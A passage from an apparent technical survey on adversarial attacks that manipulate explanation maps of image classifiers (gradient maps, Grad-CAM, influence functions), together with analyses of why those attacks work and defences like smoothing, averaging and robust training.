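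Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. both use softplus in place of ReLU only to find the altered image. They then test that image on the original ReLU network, so the attack's success does not depend on the substitution.

The choice of $\beta$ is a compromise. A large value keeps the softplus network close to the original but leaves it almost flat away from the borders. In the example, raising $\beta$ from 100 to 1,000 makes the slope at the starting point more than 400 times smaller. A small value gives a useful slope, but the map can then come from a network noticeably different from the original. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results by raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search. For DenseNet-121, one of the networks they attacked, they had to raise it from 30 to 300 because the softplus map did not resemble the real one at lower values.

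### How far the maps moved

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the top-k and centre-of-mass attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The label stayed the same for every image and the network's confidence changed little.

Both attacks changed the maps far more than the random noise described earlier, which displaced most of the 1,000 most salient pixels. The two attacks were about equally strong by top-k intersection and rank correlation, but the centre-of-mass attack changed the maps' appearance more. Of the measures the researchers tried, the distance the centre of mass moved best matched how different two maps looked to a viewer.

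Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, both here and on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, but it was still vulnerable. The evidence for the target-region attack consists of examples such as the truck rather than averages, because someone has to choose a suitable region in each photograph.

The attack on influence functions needs no repeated steps. In the formula for $I(z_i, z_t)$, only the factor $\nabla_\theta L(z_t)$ depends on the test image, so a program can compute the rest once. Ghorbani and colleagues then lower the influence of the three most influential training images with a single step of the full size:

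$$\delta = -\epsilon \, \text{sign}\Big( \nabla_{x_t} \sum_{i=1}^{3} I(z_i, z_t) \Big)$$

They tried this on the classifier of roses and sunflowers from the first section, an Inception network pretrained on ImageNet whose last layer they had retrained on 1,000 flower pictures. On 200 test images with a limit of 8, an average of only 2 of the 5 most influential training images stayed in the top 5, and the influence scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about the same size changed the scores much less, leaving a rank correlation of 0.8. Because only the last layer was retrained, the experiment tests a simplified version of influence functions. This simplification is common because the matrix $H$ is very large for a whole network.

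### Copying a chosen explanation

An attacker who wants to tell a particular story needs more than a large change. Dombrowski and colleagues set out to reproduce an entire map. Let $\phi^t$ be the target map and $F(x)$ the list of the network's outputs for all classes. Their search lowers

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi^t \rVert^2 + \gamma \, \lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert^2$$

by gradient descent on the pixels of $x'$. The first term draws the map towards the target. The second holds all the outputs in place, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. Unlike the search by Ghorbani and colleagues, this one has no fixed perturbation budget. It starts at the original image and takes small steps, and the researchers measured afterwards how far the picture had changed.

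The experiments tested the attack on six explanation methods: gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. For each method, the attack ran on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images with VGG-16. A second random image supplied the target map each time. Most runs took 1,500 steps.

With all six methods, the altered images received maps that closely resembled the targets. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the outputs was on the order of 0.001. Attacks on gradient maps worked about equally well on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

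The success against guided backpropagation and LRP is a little surprising, because the guided backpropagation map hardly changed in the panda experiment. But Nie and colleagues had searched for a change that would affect the label, while Dombrowski and colleagues searched for one that would affect the map. A map can be nearly the same for every class and still depend heavily on small details of the image, so these methods can be both insensitive to the model's decision and unstable.

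The paper describes the target as arbitrary, but the targets in the main experiment were maps of other photographs, which already look plausible. The example that spells out "this explanation was manipulated" suggests that less natural targets also work, but it is only one example.

### Patches with a known cause

None of these attacks shows that the new map is wrong. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) point out in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* that an altered image may contain stronger evidence for the same class in a new place, in which case the map should move there. To rule this out, they built a test in which they knew which part of the image caused the prediction.

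The researchers paste a square patch into a corner of the photograph, covering about 8% of its area. The patch is visible and its pixels can take any value, but the rest of the photograph stays the same. If the network's answer changes from "French bulldog" to "soccer ball", the patch must have caused the change, so a good explanation of "soccer ball" should highlight the patch.

An ordinary adversarial patch, designed only to change the label, usually does light up in a Grad-CAM map. Subramanya and colleagues added a penalty for heat inside the patch. Writing $\hat{G}^t$ for the Grad-CAM map of the target class $t$, scaled to add up to 1, they minimise

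$$\ell(x'; t) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{patch}} \hat{G}^t_i(x')$$

where $\ell$ is small if the network assigns the image to class $t$. The table gives the share of the map's heat that fell inside the patch. A completely uniform map would put 8.2% there.

| Network | Heat in an ordinary patch | Heat in the hidden patch | Images on which the hidden patch produced the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
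| VGG-19 | 76.3% | 6.8% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 93.6% |
| GAIN | 37.9% | 3.2% | 94.7% |

The VGG-19 row covers 50,000 images. In that test, the hidden patch produced the target label less often than an ordinary patch, which did so almost every time. GAIN, a network trained on outlines of objects to improve its Grad-CAM maps, was no safer than the others.

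A suspicious viewer might notice an unusually cold corner in the map, so a variant of the attack makes the map more even by drawing heat towards the opposite corner. With this variant, the patch held 15% of the heat, still far below the 77% for an ordinary patch.

Subramanya and colleagues also trained one patch for each of 20 classes on GAIN, to work on photographs not used in the search. Every hidden patch held less than 4% of the heat on average, and 19 of the 20 produced their target label on more than 84% of test images. The exception was the patch for "cow", at 34%. Some ordinary patches, which were not designed to hide from Grad-CAM, also held almost none of the heat. The one for "bus" produced its label on 93% of images but held about 0% of the heat, and the one for "potted plant" produced its label on 99% but held about 1%. In these cases, Grad-CAM missed a known cause without any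 attack on the explanation.

One possible reason is that each cell in the last convolutional layer responds to a large area of the image. Pixels in the patch can raise the activation of a cell some distance away, and Grad-CAM draws the heat at that cell's position. If so, the map correctly shows where in the layer the evidence appears, but it misleads readers who take it to show which pixels matter.

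Because the cause of the prediction is known, this is much better evidence of unfaithfulness than a map that merely changes. But it applies only to wrong predictions caused by a conspicuous square, and it does not show how often Grad-CAM misplaces the cause of a normal, correct prediction.

### Changing the label and keeping the map

An attacker who changes the prediction may also want the heat map to look unchanged. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack designed to do both with small changes spread over the whole image. Its objective adds a penalty for the wrong label to a penalty for the wrong map, much like the two-term loss above, but the target label is now a different class. The search first takes several hundred steps towards the new label alone, then optimizes for the label and the map together.

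They tested four different kinds of explanation method: the plain gradient, CAM (the forerunner of Grad-CAM), MASK and RTS. MASK searches for the smallest part of the image that lowers the class score when replaced by noise. RTS uses a second network, trained to produce such a mask in one pass.

MASK is awkward to attack because it produces its map by running a search, which the attacker would have to repeat in full each time the image changes. Zhang and colleagues instead alternate between small updates to the mask and small updates to the image, and replace their estimate with the true map about every 50 steps.

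On 1,000 ImageNet images, the attack produced the chosen wrong label at least 96% of the time on both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with average confidence of 0.98 or more. The highlighted regions stayed close to those of the original image. Their overlap, which is the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either, averaged above 0.5 for every method and above 0.9 for RTS. On a prize-winning skin lesion classifier, the average overlap was above 0.62.

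In another experiment, the target label was random and the target map was a rectangle or circle at a random place in the image. The attack still produced the target label on at least 99% of images, and the resulting maps were much closer to the random shapes than to the original maps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network and its explanation are only partly linked, which lets an attacker manipulate the label and the map separately.

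Gradient maps were the hardest to preserve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the attack disturbs the gradient when using it to change the label. They support the idea with a short proof about integrated gradients. If the original image is the baseline, the attributions of the altered image add up to the change in the class probability, so they cannot all be near zero after a confident change of label. They concede that this constraint is loose. A probability can rise by at most 1, which averages only 0.00002 per pixel over the 50,176 pixels of a standard input.

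### Searching without access to the model's internals

Every attack described so far needs gradients, so the attacker must have a copy of the network. An outsider using a commercial service may see only the network's answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could train a substitute network and attack that, but they did not test this.

Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, attack the service directly. They assume that it returns the class outputs and the heat map for any image. Their loss has the same two terms as the one by Dombrowski and colleagues, but they estimate its gradient from trial and error. At each step the program draws $n$ images $z_1, \dots, z_n$ at random around the current image $x'$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and asks for the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of each:

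$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(x') \approx \frac{1}{n \sigma^2} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(z_k) \, (z_k - x')$$

Suppose the image is a single pixel, $\sigma$ is 1, and the program tries values one unit above and one unit below the current one. If the losses are 5 and 3 respectively, the estimated gradient is $(5 - 3)/2 = 1$. The loss grows with the pixel's value, so the search lowers that value. The method doesn't need softplus because it compares images some distance apart, so it can detect the jump in an explanation map between two linear regions.

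The tests covered five explanation methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, with two networks for each dataset and 100 pairs of images for each combination. Tamam and colleagues report that the search could make several of the methods produce a chosen map while the picture looked virtually the same. The search could use up to 50,000 queries per image. That is feasible for a developer testing a system, but the operator of a live service would have a good chance of noticing so many near-copies of one photograph.

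*SAFARI* (2022) also needs only to query the model. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered images and repeatedly combines and mutates the most successful ones. It treats the explanation method as a black box too, so it can test LIME, which has no convenient gradient. Baniecki and Biecek list SAFARI experiments on digits, small photographs and faces.

*SAFARI* estimates how likely random changes are to produce a misleading explanation. The worst case may be so rare that nobody would meet it by accident. Plain sampling measures very small probabilities poorly, so the method breaks the rare event into a chain of less rare ones, such as an explanation map that moves slightly, then further, then far enough to mislead. If each of six stages has a probability of 1 in 10 given the one before, the final event has a probability of 1 in a million, and a few thousand samples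 may be enough to estimate it. This probability is more relevant than the worst case to someone worried about camera noise, but much less relevant to someone worried about an attacker.

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, do not use a search. They take the class to which the network gives its second-highest score and pick a photograph that it assigns to that class with high confidence. They select the highest-scored positive pixel values from that photograph's attribution and blend them into the original image at the same positions, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0.03 and 0.15. If the original image shows a dog and the second-highest class is "cat", this adds a faint trace of the most cat-like pixels.

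They tested the attack on ResNet-18 and on ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares instead of using convolutions. The comparison was random noise. Changes are the total absolute difference between two maps as a percentage of the original map's total, so they can exceed 100%. These are the results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over many reference images, at the weakest blend of 0.03:

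| Share of positive pixel values blended in | ResNet-18: attack | ResNet-18: noise | ViT-B16: attack | ViT-B16: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 54.2% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 49.0% | 41.9% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 120.5% | 59.0% |

The attack changed the transformer's maps about twice as much as noise did. It changed ResNet-18's maps only modestly more than noise did, and less than noise when 5% or fewer of the values were altered. The transformer's predictions changed less under attack than ResNet-18's, so a network with more stable predictions can have less stable explanations.

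The comparison with noise somewhat overstates the attack's strength. At the same settings, the blended images differed more from the originals than the noisy ones did, and the network's confidence also changed more. A fairer test would make the two kinds of change equally visible. The size of $\alpha$ matters for the same reason. A blend of 0.03 changes a pixel by at most about 8 units, which is similar to the limit in the earlier experiments, but a blend of 0.15 can change it by 38. The attack is also untargeted, so an attacker can use it to spoil an explanation but cannot choose what replaces it. However, it takes few enough resources that almost anyone with access to a model's predictions and maps could try it.

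### Transfer between explanation methods

An attacker may not know which explanation method the user will choose. Zhang and colleagues therefore took images designed to keep one method's map unchanged and computed the maps of the other methods. The table gives the average difference per pixel from the original image's map on ResNet-50. Low numbers mean the attack stayed hidden. The last column shows results for an ordinary attack that changed the label without trying to preserve the explanation.

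| Map computed with | Attack on gradient | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Attack on label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Each attack worked well against the explanation method it was designed for. Against other methods, it usually did little better than an attack not designed to hide, and the attack designed against MASK was far more conspicuous in RTS maps. Attacks on CAM transferred best, but only partially.

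These numbers are also some evidence that the forged maps were wrong. An unchanged map would be accurate if the network really did use the same part of the image for its new, incorrect label. But in that case the other three methods should also have produced unchanged maps, and mostly they did not. At the least, a normal-looking map from one method was poor evidence that the network was working normally.

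Attacks transfer better between explanation methods that measure similar things. Baniecki and Biecek describe attacks on one gradient-based method that also fool others of the same family. The patches that Subramanya and colleagues designed to stay hidden from Grad-CAM were also partly hidden from a method that slides a small black box over the image and records how far the score falls. On GAIN, the patch's share of the resulting map dropped from 80% to 32%. That is still about four times its share of a uniform map, so an attentive user could have found the patch.

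A tester therefore has to attack each explanation method separately, because withstanding images designed against another method is very weak evidence of robustness. Low transfer also suggests that users compare several methods of different kinds, which can expose an attack designed for only one of them. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects this comparison could add a penalty for each method to the search, but they leave open how well this would work.

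## Why small changes move explanations, and what the remedies achieve

Attacks on gradient maps succeed because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump where its output hardly changes. One of the smallest examples is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which a network can compute with a single ReLU.

When the input moves from $(1.00, 0.99)$ to $(0.99, 1.00)$, the output stays at 1.00 but the gradient flips from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. With softplus in place of the ReLU, a lower $\beta$ makes the switch more gradual:

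| Version of the network | Output at both points | First gradient component, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1 and 0 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 1.003 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 1.06 | 0.525 and 0.475 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 1.69 | 0.5025 and 0.4975 |

At $\beta = 1$ the component moves by only 0.005, but the output column shows that the smoothed network no longer computes the maximum.

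For a smooth network, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient with the Hessian $H$, here the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the input:

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H \delta$$

With $\beta = 100$, the formula predicts that the first component falls by 0.39 in the example, and it actually falls by 0.46. With the original ReLU, $H$ is zero at both points, so the formula predicts no change. It misses the actual change, which happens entirely at the kink where $x_1 = x_2$. A linear model has no kinks and its Hessian is zero everywhere, so its gradient is the same for every input.

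### The role of input dimension

Ghorbani and colleagues also hold the number of input features responsible. Their example is a one-layer model with score $g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a non-linear function. A small change $\delta$ alters each feature's gradient by the proportion

$$\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)} \; w \cdot \delta$$

An attacker who moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign makes $w \cdot \delta$ equal to $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the weight vector has length 1 and all its entries are the same size, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and about 388 for a standard ImageNet image with 150,528. Consistent with this, CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet images, although the two experiments used different networks.

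The example does not quite support the conclusion. The proportion is the same for every feature, so all the feature scores grow or shrink together and keep their ranking. Ghorbani and co-authors divide their maps by the total, and a map scaled this way does not change at all. The same $\delta$ also changes the model's score most efficiently, so this attack would disturb the prediction but not the explanation.

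A second layer makes the difference. If the score is $\sum_j v_j \, g(w_j \cdot x)$, the gradient is a mixture of the weight vectors $w_j$, and it changes by approximately

$$\sum_j v_j \, g''(w_j \cdot x) \, (w_j \cdot \delta) \, w_j$$

An attacker can now change the features' relative scores by strengthening one vector in the mixture and leaving the others alone. In the softplus version of the maximum, the gradient is $(0, 1) + s \, (1, -1)$, and the attack changes $s$.

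For a simplified two-layer network, Ghorbani and co-authors show that the change that moves the gradient most generally has a different direction from the change that moves the score most. They also measure the angle between these directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and conclude that the fragility of the explanation and the fragility of the prediction can be orthogonal. This is to be expected, because two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. It helps explain how an attack can alter a map and leave the prediction in place, since a small step perpendicular to the gradient barely changes the score. Dimension also matters because a limit of $\epsilon$ per pixel allows a total movement of $\epsilon \sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions.

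### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the inputs with one particular score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface at every point. An attack that holds the score constant moves along the surface, so the gradient turns as fast as the surface bends. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, which leaves the pixels' relative scores unchanged. For two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface,

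$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}| \, d(p, p_0) \le \beta \, C \, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $d(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between $p$ and $p_0$, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights.

For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the surface with output 1.00 consists of two straight lines that meet at a right angle at $(1, 1)$. The gradient is constant along each line and turns by 90 degrees at the corner, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus rounds off the corner and reduces the largest curvature to $\beta / \sqrt{2}$. With $\beta = 100$, the curvature bound on the change in the scaled gradient between the two example points is 1.04, and the actual change is 0.84. With $\beta = 1$, both are about 0.01.

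The theorem assumes a softplus network whose gradient does not come close to zero near $p$, and two points on a connected piece of the surface. It covers only the gradient method, and only changes that keep the score exactly constant. The constant $C$ can also be enormous for a deep network, because the proof multiplies together the sizes of the weight matrices in all the layers. Ghorbani and co-authors derive a similar product in an appendix and warn that such bounds are rarely tight. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect that lowering $\beta$ helps, but no useful estimate of how much.

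Two images can also be much farther apart along the surface than in a straight line. If the surface is tightly folded, two images that look the same may be far apart along it, so the theorem allows their maps to be very different.

### The dispute over fault

This doesn't settle whether the explanation method or the network is at fault. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that it is the network, and the example of the maximum supports their view, since each of its two gradients is correct at the point where it is computed.

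But the maximum also supports the reader's objection that such a local explanation is of little use even when it is correct. At $(1.00, 0.99)$, the gradient implies that raising $x_2$ has no effect. That is true for an increase of up to 0.01, but an increase of 0.10 raises the output to 1.09. The gradient would mislead someone who cannot perceive a difference of 0.01 or cannot control the feature that finely.

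The two sides are partly talking about different sizes of change. When $x_2$ goes up by 0.10, the smoothed gradient $(0.5, 0.5)$ predicts a rise of 0.05, which is closer to the true rise of 0.09 than the exact gradient's prediction of 0. For an increase of 0.01, the exact gradient correctly predicts no rise, while the smoothed one predicts a rise of 0.005. Heat maps are normally presented without the size of change they apply to, so a reader cannot tell whether one describes the smaller change or the larger one.

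The choice of remedy depends partly on what researchers think causes the instability. Ghorbani and co-authors suggest changing the network, for example by rounding its inputs to discrete levels or training it to be less non-linear. Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the explanation instead and leave the network unchanged. This takes less work, but if the network's sensitivity does vary from one image to the next, a stable map must omit some of that variation.

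### Smoothing

In β-smoothing, Dombrowski and co-authors compute the explanation on a copy of the network in which softplus replaces every ReLU, while the original network still makes the predictions. They find that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, has a similar effect. Dombrowski and co-authors prove that, for a network with one layer, β-smoothing gives exactly the average that SmoothGrad would reach with unlimited samples and a suitable noise distribution. For deeper networks, they report only that the two methods' maps look similar. In the example of the maximum, suppose SmoothGrad adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each feature. The first component of the average gradient is then the probability that the noisy $x_1$ exceeds the noisy $x_2$. It falls from 0.528 to 0.472, whereas the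 first component of the plain gradient falls from 1 to 0.

SmoothGrad needs a pass through the network for each sample, whereas β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass in total. Too few samples also make the SmoothGrad map unstable. In the example, the random error with 50 samples is about 0.07, larger than the 0.056 change caused by moving the input.

Dombrowski and co-authors first tried smoothing on images that they had altered to fool the unsmoothed maps. As they lowered $\beta$, the original map gradually returned for all six of their explanation methods. This is a weak test, because the images were not designed to defeat smoothing. They then ran an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, by searching for image changes that would manipulate the smoothed maps. In 100 attacks each on gradient and LRP maps, both kinds of smoothing usually kept the map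 further from the attacker's target than it was without smoothing, even though the image changes were at least as large. β-smoothing also made the other four methods harder to attack.

These results come from charts of similarity scores, which show that the β-smoothed maps were more robust but not immune. Most attacks on the smoothed maps ran for 500 steps or fewer, while most attacks on the unsmoothed maps ran for 1,500. Dombrowski and co-authors may have found that extra steps did not help, but the comparison would be more convincing if both sets of attacks had run for the same number of steps.

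### Whether a smoothed map describes the deployed model

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, object that β-smoothing uses one network to classify and another to explain, which in their view defeats the purpose of the explanation. The objection is serious at low $\beta$. In the two-feature example, the smoothed copy with $\beta = 1$ outputs 1.69 where the real network outputs 1.00, and such errors can build up over many layers.

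In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) measured how well such a copy classifies. They trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes, and then replaced its ReLUs with a smoother function. The copy's explanations became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, the rate for random guessing. A vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 67% to 59%. The drop in accuracy depends on the network and on $\beta$, so a developer who uses β-smoothing should at least check how often the copy agrees with the original.

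Dombrowski and colleagues also note that as $\beta$ falls, gradient maps look more like the maps of LRP, PatternAttribution and guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation maps partly copy the input image and hardly depend on the class. If smoothed maps share some of this fault, they are stable partly because they depend little on the model's decision. The visual resemblance does not prove this, but stability tests alone could not rule it out.

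The objection mostly does not apply to SmoothGrad, because SmoothGrad queries the deployed network. Its map shows that network's average sensitivity over noisy copies of an image, and a reader who knows the amount of noise can interpret it correctly. The map can still be wrong about the original image, and the noisy copies may be unlike any real photograph.

A developer can also train the network with softplus from the start, so that the same network produces both the classifications and the explanations. When Mehrpanah and co-authors did this with ResNet-50, its accuracy was 75%, two percentage points below the ReLU version, and its explanation maps were much harder to change. This seems to be the better way to use softplus, although it doesn't help a network that is already in service.

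### Averaging several methods

Rieger and Hansen propose a defence that leaves the network unchanged. They compute maps with several explanation methods, scale each map so that its scores add up to 1, and take the average. Their theoretical argument supposes that each image $n$ has a true explanation $\hat{E}_n$. Write $E_{j,n}$ for the map from method $j$ and $\bar{E}_n$ for the average of the $J$ maps. Then

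$$\frac{1}{J} \sum_j \|E_{j,n} - \hat{E}_n\|^2 = \|\bar{E}_n - \hat{E}_n\|^2 + \frac{1}{J} \sum_j \|E_{j,n} - \bar{E}_n\|^2$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the average map is at least as close to the truth as the methods are on average. Suppose a pixel's true score is 0.5 and two methods give it 0.3 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The average of their scores is 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.01. But if the methods give 0.5 and 0.9, the average is worse than the first method alone. The equation also holds for any choice of $\hat{E}_n$, so it cannot show that a true explanation exists or that the methods are close to it. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the methods share.

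Zhang and colleagues had left open how well an attack on several methods at once would work. Rieger and Hansen tested this on VGG-16, using the average of the maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP. Their attacker knows the network, the methods and their weights in the average, and tries to reproduce the map of another image. The table shows the mean increase in similarity to that target map over 100 images. A score of 0 means that the attack brought the map no closer to the target.

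| Explanation under attack | Gain in correlation with the target | Gain in overlap of the top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The average reduced the attacker's gain by about a third in correlation and roughly half in overlap. That is a real improvement for computing two extra maps, but the attacker could still move the explanation a good part of the way to the target. The average was barely better than the plain gradient by mean squared error. Integrated gradients did worst in correlation here, although it was the hardest method to attack in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. Those attacks were untargeted, which suggests that how methods rank for stability depends on the type of attack.

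Rieger and Hansen suspect that averaging different methods smooths the map, much as SmoothGrad does. The average may also be harder to manipulate because the search has to work against three methods at once, and an input change that alters one method's map may not alter the others. Two of the three methods are also relatively insensitive to the predicted class, so some of the average map's stability may again come from a lack of faithfulness. However, the average map did at least as well as every single method when the researchers removed highlighted regions from ImageNet photographs and measured the fall in the class score. That test used five networks and a slightly different set of methods, and it has the usual weakness that images with missing regions differ from those the networks were trained on.

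Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, report that averaging also works against the attack by Ghorbani and co-authors. They present it as a defence against "fairwashing", where a company makes a discriminatory model look innocent. Their experiments do not establish this, because the attackers alter only images, whereas a company also controls the model.

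### Training for stable explanations

Training can make the network itself smoother, so the map describes the deployed model without later correction. The usual approach adds a penalty to the training loss. One of the earlier examples is Robust Attribution Regularization (Jiefeng Chen and co-authors, 2019), which Mehrpanah and colleagues list with several later variants.

Mehrpanah and co-authors compared six remedies with ordinary training. They measured sensitivity by searching for the small image change that turns the gradient map furthest. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the old and new maps, the score is $2 \sin(\alpha / 2)$ minus a penalty for any change in the network's outputs. Ignoring the penalty, the score is 0 if the map does not move and about 1.41 if the new map is perpendicular to the old one. The average of 0.61 for an ordinary ResNet-50 then corresponds to a turn of about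 36 degrees, and a score of 0.10 to about 6 degrees. All the networks in the table were trained from scratch on Imagenette.

| Remedy | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | Ordinary |
| Smoother units after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | Ordinary |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | Ordinary |
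| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About four times ordinary |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | Extra passes at each step |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | Extra passes at each step |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | Ordinary |

The gradient penalty discourages large gradients of the correct class's log-probability with respect to the pixels. It takes a lot of computation because the program has to differentiate a gradient. A small gradient can still be unstable. For example, multiplying $\max(x_1, x_2)$ by 0.1 shrinks its gradient tenfold, but the gradient still switches from one feature to the other at the same point. The penalty nevertheless worked well in these experiments, and it also gave the best accuracy. Adversarial training uses images altered to cause wrong predictions. It is meant to make the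 predicted label robust, so its benefit for explanations is a by-product. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

Some of these numbers may look better than they should because of how the researchers ran the attack. They explain log-probabilities instead of raw scores, which have non-zero second derivatives even in a ReLU network, so the search can run without softplus. But the kinks in the ReLUs, which caused all of the change in the example of the maximum, still add nothing to the gradient that the search follows. An attacker who used softplus to find the kinks might well move the maps further.

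Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, penalise changes in the explanation directly. For each training image $x$, their program finds an altered image $x'$ that raises the classification error. It then adds to the loss

$$\text{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x')\big) + 0.2 \, \|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\|_2$$

where $\Phi$ is the Grad-CAM map and KL measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved. Another term pulls the Grad-CAM map towards a reference map. Earlier work used outlines drawn by people as the reference, but Chen and co-authors use a grey-scale copy of the photograph, which saves the cost of annotation.

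They trained ResNet-50 networks on two collections of photographs, one of everyday objects and one from wildlife cameras. The method added 16% to training time and left ordinary accuracy about the same. Accuracy under attack rose from 39% to 98% on one set of objects and from 4% to 42% at one camera location. However, these attacks were designed to change the label, so the results show that the predictions became more robust but give little evidence about whether anyone could still move the Grad-CAM maps.

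The tests of explanation quality gave mixed results. At another camera location, removing the highlighted region lowered the class probability by 86 percentage points, compared with 55 for ordinary training, so the region contained evidence that the network needed. But keeping only the highlighted region lowered the probability by 51 points, compared with 26 for ordinary training, so the region contained less of the evidence than with ordinary training. The grey-scale reference is also questionable because it rewards a map for resembling the photograph's brightness, which may have nothing to do with what the network uses.

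Chen and co-authors also offer a theoretical reason to stabilise explanations. If the gradient of the network's output changes slowly and is small in the background, replacing the background cannot change the prediction much. The reasoning is sound, but their training stabilises Grad-CAM maps, which are a different quantity from this gradient.

### Robustness from ordinary training

The last method in the table on training remedies needs no penalty. Mehrpanah and colleagues raise the learning rate, the size of each training step, until training is almost unstable. Suppose the loss near its minimum is $\frac{1}{2} a \theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$, so that $a$ is the curvature. A step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta a$, and the weight moves away from the minimum if $\eta a$ is greater than 2. Large steps therefore favour flat minima. With $\eta = 0.1$, for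 example, training cannot settle in any minimum with a curvature above 20.

This concerns curvature with respect to the weights, whereas the stability of a gradient map depends on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so a small change to either has a similar effect on the layer's output. Mehrpanah and co-authors prove that, on average and up to approximation, raising the learning rate does not increase the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. They assume that training is near convergence, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that a certain ratio between activations, weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises. ReLU networks do not strictly satisfy the differentiability assumption, so the evidence for them comes mainly from the experiments.

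In those experiments, the higher learning rate matched or nearly matched the compute-intensive gradient penalty on every measure, which makes it an attractive remedy for anyone already planning to train a network. But the evidence comes from small datasets and networks trained from scratch, and Mehrpanah and co-authors leave large datasets and pretrained transformers to future work. The result also complicates earlier comparisons of stability. If the learning rate alone can reduce sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, a difference between two networks may be due more to their training than to their design.

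The benefit often does not extend to explanations based on attention. A transformer's attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next layer, and some explanation methods display these weights as a map. The softmax function makes the weights add up to 1. With two image patches, an attacker who can push the weights from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(1, 0)$ moves them a distance of 0.71. If the weights cannot become more uneven than $(0.6, 0.4)$, the attacker can move them at most 0.14 from the same starting point.

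Mehrpanah and co-authors prove a general version of this in terms of entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly. The lower a layer's entropy can go, the further its attention map can move. A higher learning rate steadies gradient maps but can make attention maps less stable, because it tends to produce larger attention weight matrices, which allow lower entropy. The proof concerns how far the attention weights could move in principle, not how far a small change to an image would move them. In the first layer of the vision transformer, however, measured sensitivity rose as attention became more concentrated.

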